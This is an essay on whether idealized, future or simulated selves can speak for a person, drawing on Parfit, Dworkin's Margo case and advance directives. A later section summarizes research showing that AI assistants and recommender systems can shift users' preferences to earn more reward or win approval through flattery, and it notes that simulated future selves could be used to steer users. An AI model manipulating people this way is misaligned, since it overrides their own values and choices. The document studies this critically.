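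Mara also could not settle the matter by dividing and letting each successor choose a different treatment. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit considers a man torn between duty and desire who plans, before he divides, for one successor to do his duty and the other to do as he likes. Parfit points out that the successor assigned the duty would wake up facing the same dilemma. Both of Mara's successors would likewise wake up wondering how much prayer matters compared with years of nursing.

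Combining the two idealized Maras would not help much either. Parfit also describes fusion, in which two people become one. If one loves Giotto and the other Palladio, the resulting person can love both. But if one hates red hair and always votes Labour, while the other loves red hair and always votes Conservative, the result is a floating voter who is indifferent to red hair. A fusion of the two Maras might be lukewarm about God and have no strong preference between the treatments. Her indifference would come from two opposite convictions cancelling out, so it would not be evidence that the choice is unimportant.

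The two idealized Maras may still agree about a great deal. Both might tell the nurse not to refuse treatment altogether. If hundreds of other Maras who had studied in different orders said the same, she would have good reason to listen, because their agreement would be unlikely to depend on what she happened to read first. Where the two disagree, she would not need to know which of them was Mara before asking each for reasons and seeing which ones she can accept, as she would with two doctors.

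## Whether speaking for someone requires being that person

Suppose surgeons find a complication while Mara is under anaesthetic, and her sister must decide what they should do. The sister is a different person, but her decision counts in a way that a stranger's would not, because Mara named her on a form before the operation. So the second premise of the argument against idealized selves, that a different person's wishes have no special standing, is false as stated. A defender of the premise can answer that the sister gets her standing from Mara, and that Mara has not signed a form for an idealized self. That is a fair answer, but it makes standing depend on the form rather than on who the sister is.

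### Three grounds for standing

An idealized Mara might have a claim to choose the nurse's treatment because her wishes are the nurse's own, because she knows best, or because the nurse appointed her. These three grounds are easy to confuse when the idealized Mara merely knows which treatment works, since she wants what the nurse wants and knows more, and the nurse would gladly let her choose. If she is idealized further, one ground may hold without the others.

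The first ground depends on why a person's own wishes count. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, asks why anyone should respect a patient's refusal of a life-saving amputation. His answer, the "integrity view", is that autonomy lets people shape their lives by their own character and convictions. The nurse's wish to get well is part of the life she is shaping, and the better-informed Mara's choice of treatment follows from that wish. The thousand-year Mara may want her to give up prayer, which may not follow from anything the nurse cares about. This ground therefore weakens as their values diverge, even if the two Maras are one person. If every possible Mara's wishes counted as Mara's own, the wishes of a Mara who grew up cruel would count too.

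Dworkin contrasts the integrity view with an evidentiary view, on which we should respect people's decisions because they usually know their own interests best. He objects that we also let people act against what they themselves think is good for them. Some smokers wish they didn't smoke, and some patients turn down treatment so that others can have it. If knowledge gave authority, a good doctor could overrule all of them. Knowledge gives us a reason to believe someone, but it gives us the same reason to believe anyone else who knows as much. An idealized Mara may know how the nurse's night shifts felt, but so might an outsider who had studied a complete record of the nurse's brain.

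Appointment is different because it can give standing to one particular adviser, whoever that adviser is. But it covers only what the person meant it to cover. A hospital form doesn't authorize Mara's sister to sell Mara's house. If Mara tells an AI to pick the treatment she would choose after ten more years of reading, she hasn't asked it to decide whether she should keep praying. She could also limit the appointment to wishes at short distance, which she would readily accept once someone explained them. And she could say which idealized self she means. If one idealized Mara has read in a convent and another in a teaching hospital, Mara can name the hospital reader, though neither has a better claim to be her.

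It is less clear that she could appoint a Mara whose concepts no human being can hold. If a woman signs a contract in a language she can't read, her friends may doubt that she agreed to what it says. Yudkowsky's proposal raises a further problem, because Fred appoints nobody. One of its conditions is that the AI should extrapolate people as they would wish it to, but this does not amount to an appointment, because the AI would be relying on a wish it attributes to Fred and not on anything Fred has said or done.

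### "So what?"

Mark Johnston's "So what?" challenges the second ground. In the passage Noggle quotes, Johnston adds that people can give this reply "without showing any contempt for reason or value". They may have no reason to enter the ideal condition or to match their evaluations to those they would have in it. If he is right, a person could accept everything an idealized self's defenders say about its knowledge and still see no reason to listen to it.

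Railton has a good reply in a case like that of Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller who wants milk. If Lonnie says "So what?" to his informed self's advice, that self can tell him that milk will make him feel worse, and Lonnie wants to feel better. But a doctor could tell him the same thing, so the reply doesn't show that his informed self deserves more attention than the doctor.

Sobel could give a different reply. He compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clean the taster's palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure he is equally hungry each time, all without having any particular answer in mind. If the test shows that he likes pistachio best, and he only wants to enjoy his dessert, he can hardly say "So what?"

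But suppose preparing for the test had permanently changed his palate. The result would then be accurate for his new palate, and he could reasonably ask what it had to do with the dessert in front of him. Johnston's challenge therefore remains unanswered for idealized selves who care about different things than the actual person does.

### Caring about a self and obeying it

Parfit used fission to argue that people can have as much reason to care about a successor who is not them as about their own future. If concern doesn't require identity, perhaps authority doesn't either, but concern and authority don't always go together. Parents care deeply about a baby but don't let the baby decide when to cross the road, and a judge has authority over defendants without feeling special concern for them.

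Concern would also run from the nurse to the woman she will become, while authority would run the other way. The nurse may care about that woman, but the question is whether the woman can tell the nurse what to do. A young worker saves for her old age because she cares about the old woman she will be, not because the old woman has ordered her to.

So Parfit's claim gives a reason to doubt that authority requires identity, but it does not establish that an idealized self has authority. If nothing that matters in survival is lost just because a successor isn't Mara, it would be surprising if the successor lost the standing to speak for her for that reason alone. Anyone defending the premise needs to explain why identity should matter more for authority than it does in survival.

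Parfit's work also suggests that standing to speak for someone may come in degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, Jeff McMahan holds that people's special concern for their own past and future should weaken as psychological connections weaken, even within a single life. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that McMahan must then accept that the authority of one stage of a life over another weakens too.

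DeGrazia has suggested that a person's own life story can strengthen this concern, because someone who sees a later stage as a true part of their story would have more reason to care about it. The encyclopedia calls this odd, since rational concern for one's future should not be a matter of choice. That seems a fair objection about concern, but it has less force against a similar claim about authority, because people can choose to give even a stranger the power to sign for them.

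### Margo and the woman who signed

In medicine, people use advance directives to try to govern a later stage of their lives. While competent, they give instructions about how others should treat them if they can no longer decide. Some directives name a proxy, and others specify what to do.

Ronald Dworkin's best-known case, from *Life's Dominion* (1993), is Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no apparent order, and a medical student who visited her thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagines that years earlier she had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia, and he asks what doctors should do if she now needs such treatment.

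Dworkin answers that the directive should prevail. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a painting session, from critical interests, such as having what one cares about come true. A sailor may have a critical interest in his boat being preserved, and his friends can look after it for his sake even after he dies. Likewise, Dworkin thinks the competent Margo's interest in avoiding a life with dementia is still Margo's, though she can no longer take any interest in it.

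It might seem that Margo's present wish to live cancels the old instruction. Dworkin tests this with a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions:

- *He changes his mind.* He needs blood and, while competent, pleads for it. Dworkin would give it to him, even if he is sure to be appalled tomorrow.
- *He is deranged.* The accident that made him need blood has also temporarily deranged him, and he demands the transfusion. Dworkin would withhold it if the man would be appalled on recovering his senses.

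The man wants the blood in both cases and would regret it in both. The cases differ in whether he is able to run his own life when he asks. Dworkin concludes that a new wish cancels an old decision only if the person still has that ability. Margo has lost it, so her earlier decision stands. Dworkin calls the consequences "austere" and allows that doctors might have humane reasons to treat her anyway, but he thinks doing so would violate her autonomy.

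All this assumes that Margo and the woman who signed are the same person. Rebecca Dresser objected in 1986 that, if identity depends on psychological continuity and connectedness, severe dementia may produce a new person. Under the second premise, the woman who signed would then have no more right than anyone else to decide what happens to Margo. Dworkin thinks that identity survives even the most serious dementia, but he concedes that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if it did not.

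Allen Buchanan replies in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem* (1988) that dementia severe enough to end the first person may also destroy some of the preconditions for being a person at all. There would then be no second person for the directive to overrule. Buchanan and Dan Brock later added that people have something like a property right over a successor who is not a person, much as they have a say over their own corpse. They agree that this right would not extend to a successor who is still a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even this limited right is controversial, because the successor may be conscious, unlike a corpse.

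### A claim that outlasts its owner

Persad (2018), in *Authority without identity*, accepts for the sake of argument that Margo is a new person with full moral status, but still thinks the directive can bind. In his view, people acquire rights over a body by being the first to live in it and by living in it for a long time. These rights can outlast the person who held them, which would explain why the dead can refuse organ donation.

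Persad adapts a story by the philosopher John Perry. A streetcar runs over Julia, and Mary Frances has a stroke when she sees it. A surgeon puts Julia's healthy brain into Mary Frances's healthy body. Persad adds that Mary Frances had left written instructions forbidding any such use of her body. Julia now lives in that body and has rights of her own, but it is hard to believe that Mary Frances's claim has vanished. At the least, she seems to be owed something that an unrelated woman would not be. If so, Dresser was wrong that the earlier person has no more claim than a stranger.

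The claim covers only the body, not the person who now lives in it. Persad thinks the earlier person has, at most, the rights she would have if the body were in a permanent coma. Her directive could therefore forbid moving the body to another town, but it could not authorize someone to have sex with it, because that would exploit the new occupant. His hardest case is a directive that would cause the new occupant's death. He defends it by comparing it to a pregnant woman's right to withdraw the support of her body, but admits the conclusion is difficult to accept.

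People who reject rights for the dead will not accept his starting point. But anyone who accepts it has a counterexample to the second premise, because the woman who signed would have standing through her history with a body, whether or not she was Margo.

This does not help an idealized Mara. An imagined or simulated version has never lived in the nurse's body, and a real one who developed in it came after the nurse. If a thousand years of thought turned the nurse into a different person, Persad's reasoning would give the nurse a lasting claim against her wiser successor.

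### Where the comparison with dementia fails

The woman who signed Margo's directive actually made a decision, which Dworkin considers essential. He thinks showing that a patient would probably have refused treatment is not enough, because autonomy lets people construct their own lives but does not let others construct consistent lives for them. Speculation about what a patient would have chosen can still be evidence of what is good for them. On this view, an idealized self's verdict could help settle what is good for the nurse, which is all Railton wanted from it, but it could not replace her consent.

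Courts and hospitals sometimes rely on a hypothetical choice. Under the standard of substituted judgment, a surrogate asks what patients would want in their present circumstances if they were able to decide. This is a modest idealization, because the surrogate imagines patients with an ability they used to have and relies on values they are known to have held. The surrogate does not ask what they would want after losing those values.

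The nurse is also competent, unlike Margo. Dworkin's test of competence is whether a person can direct her life by values of her own, and ordinary people who are muddled, weak-willed or inconsistent still pass. A defender of far-idealized selves might reply that competence is relative. On this view, the woman who signed decides for Margo because she could reason and plan and Margo can't, and the thousand-year Mara's abilities may exceed the nurse's by an even greater margin. But Dworkin's test doesn't depend on whether somebody else could run a person's life better, so the nurse passes it even if a cleverer Mara exists.

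Some philosophers would set the threshold lower. Agnieszka Jaworska thinks that patients keep their authority as long as they genuinely value things, even if they need help to act on their values. If an Alzheimer's patient once prized independence but now cares most about her family, Jaworska would let her current values count. For Seana Shiffrin, being able to make choices and exercise one's will may be enough. If either is right, even Margo may have a say that the woman who signed can't remove. That makes it harder to argue that a superior mind could remove the nurse's say.

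The comparison works better if the nurse herself signs an advance directive. She could direct that, if she loses her competence, her doctors should follow the advice of a simulated Mara who has read all the relevant research. The simulation would then have the same sort of standing as her sister. If Dworkin is right about the Jehovah's Witness who changed his mind, the nurse could cancel the arrangement at any time while she remained competent, even if the simulated Mara thought this was a mistake.

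### Two rankings and eight rules

The same question arises for AI systems that serve people whose preferences change, partly because of the systems' own actions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order her some.

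Their model extends a standard one called a Markov decision process, which consists of possible states of the world, actions the AI can take, the chances of moving from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The extension adds the person's state of mind, written θ, which includes their beliefs, emotions and preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ. If no single policy is best under the reward function of every θ the person could reach, the case is "normatively ambiguous", and someone has to choose which θ's scores to use.

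An invented case with Mara shows what the choice involves. An AI plans her evenings for three years and must pick one of two policies:

- *Quiet.* The AI suggests nothing. Mara spends her evenings in prayer and remains a believer.
- *Sceptics.* The AI fills her evenings with sceptical books. She is a believer during the first year and an unbeliever from then on, with no way back.

As a believer, Mara gives a year of prayer 4 points and a year of sceptical reading −2. As an unbeliever, she gives prayer −1 and sceptical reading 6. Over three years, the believer scores Quiet at 12 and Sceptics at −6, while the unbeliever scores Quiet at −3 and Sceptics at 18. The table applies the eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compare.

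| Rule | Whose scores count | Quiet | Sceptics | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Mara as she is in each year | 12 | 10 | Quiet |
| Final reward | Mara as she is at the end | 12 | 18 | Sceptics |
| Initial reward | Mara as she is at the start | 12 | −6 | Quiet |
| Natural shifts reward | Mara as she would have been in each year without the AI's influence | 12 | −6 | Quiet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Mara as she is in each year, but the AI may not alter how she changes | 12 | Ruled out | Quiet |
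| Myopic reward | Mara as she is now, looking only one year ahead | 4 | −2 | Quiet |
| Privileged reward | One chosen state of mind, here the unbeliever | −3 | 18 | Sceptics |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind, each of which must like the policy at least as much as inaction | Allowed | Ruled out by the believer | Quiet |

Carroll and colleagues place Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition under privileged reward, because it treats one set of evaluations as the correct one. If the idealized Mara is an unbeliever, the AI should choose Sceptics, and if she is a believer, it should choose Quiet. The rule doesn't determine which set of evaluations to privilege.

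Real-time reward favours a different policy over a longer period. The two policies tie at 16 points after four years, and Sceptics leads by 22 to 20 after five. The unbelieving Mara is easier to please, so creating her eventually produces a higher total. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases with one irreversible change. If the changed person's average score would be higher than any the unchanged person could reach, real-time reward favours changing them, provided the AI plans far enough ahead. They think that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time come close to following this rule.

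Final reward goes further, giving the believer's objections no weight once she has gone. Carroll and colleagues think it resembles the common method of training chatbots on people's judgments of finished answers, which can reward flattery if flattery changes how people judge.

Both rules also compare points from different states of mind, and the unbeliever's points may not be worth the same as the believer's. If we doubled the unbeliever's points, Sceptics would win under real-time reward by 22 to 12, even over three years.

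Six of the eight rules select Quiet here, but this doesn't mean the actual person's view should always prevail. The initial reward rule would protect a person's prejudice as firmly as their faith. The cautious rules can also stop an AI from doing anything useful. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, looks for an efficient policy that the person would not judge worse than doing nothing, whatever state of mind they could reach. Sometimes the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing.

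An AI that follows the actual person's scores may also interfere with that person. In an example the paper adapts from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that followed his initial scores would push him into poetry and keep him there while he lost 10 points at every step.

The same numbers can also describe a different situation. A depressed man might give a year alone 4 points and a year of company −2, but reverse his view after a year among friends. Many people who wanted the AI to leave Mara alone would want it to help him. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about an AI that turns a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and conclude that the mathematical structure of a case may not reveal the right rule. An appointment depends on whether the person asked for the change, understood it and was able to refuse it, but the model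 records only how each self scores a policy.

### Conversations with a simulated future self

In December 2025, two related experiments let people talk to AI-generated versions of their older selves. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28, each of whom named a real decision they had not settled, such as whether to become a doctor or an engineer. Most decisions concerned education, careers or moving. Participants described their lives and hopes and supplied a photograph and a voice recording. Software aged the face by 30 years and cloned the voice. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote memories for an older self who had taken one of the options and generated that self's replies.

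Some participants met the self who chose option A, some the self who chose option B, and some both. A fourth group also met a self who chose option C, which the system invented from the participant's stated goals. For the would-be doctor or engineer, C might be a professorship in bioengineering. The conversations took about seven to ten minutes. A control group of 37 thought about the decision in their usual way. All participants stated their preferred option before and after.

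| Future selves met | Change measured | This group | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only (38 people) | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% | 0.068 |
| B only (39 people) | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% | 0.054 |
| A and B (38 people) | Moved to either | 34.2% | 10.8% | 0.015 |
| A, B and C (40 people) | Chose C | 20.0% | 2.7% | 0.019 |

The two results for a single future self are weak. Neither is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, though the paper's abstract calls the effect significant, and the first amounts to about seven people against three. The paper also gives the control group's rate of moving to B as 2.7% elsewhere. There is better evidence that meeting two future selves unsettled people's choices and that meeting a third made an unfamiliar option attractive. But participants reported only what they intended to do, and those who switched tended to have weaker intentions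 afterwards. The conversations did not raise participants' sense of connection to their future selves any more than ordinary reflection.

The other experiment, *Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025), measured feelings instead of decisions. Its 92 participants were split into four groups of 23. Three groups talked to a simulated future self through text, a cloned voice or a moving avatar, and the fourth talked to a chatbot with a neutral voice. All three versions of the future self increased people's felt continuity with their future compared with the neutral chatbot, and none did significantly better than the others. Most of the gain came from picturing the future self more vividly and, for text and voice, more positively. Participants who talked to a future self did not see that self as significantly more similar to them than the control group did. So even a strong feeling of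 connection is poor evidence that a simulated self shares one's values.

These simulated selves had little claim to authority on any of the three grounds. They had some connection to the first because they drew on participants' own hopes. But they had no knowledge of the future, and joining a study does not appoint anyone to make one's decisions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also designed each future self to describe how its option could turn out well. The same young woman would have heard her future self as a doctor call medicine fulfilling or her future self as an engineer praise engineering, depending on which one she was randomly assigned to meet. If persuading her gave a future self the right to speak for her, the researchers could have given that right to either one by changing her group.

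The researchers warn that a careers service could exploit this by showing users attractive future selves in jobs with its partner companies. Users might find these future selves hard to resist because they would look and sound like them. The adviser's suggestion of bioengineering may still be a good idea, and a participant can look into the salaries, the training and whether she likes teaching, as she would need to if her aunt had suggested it.
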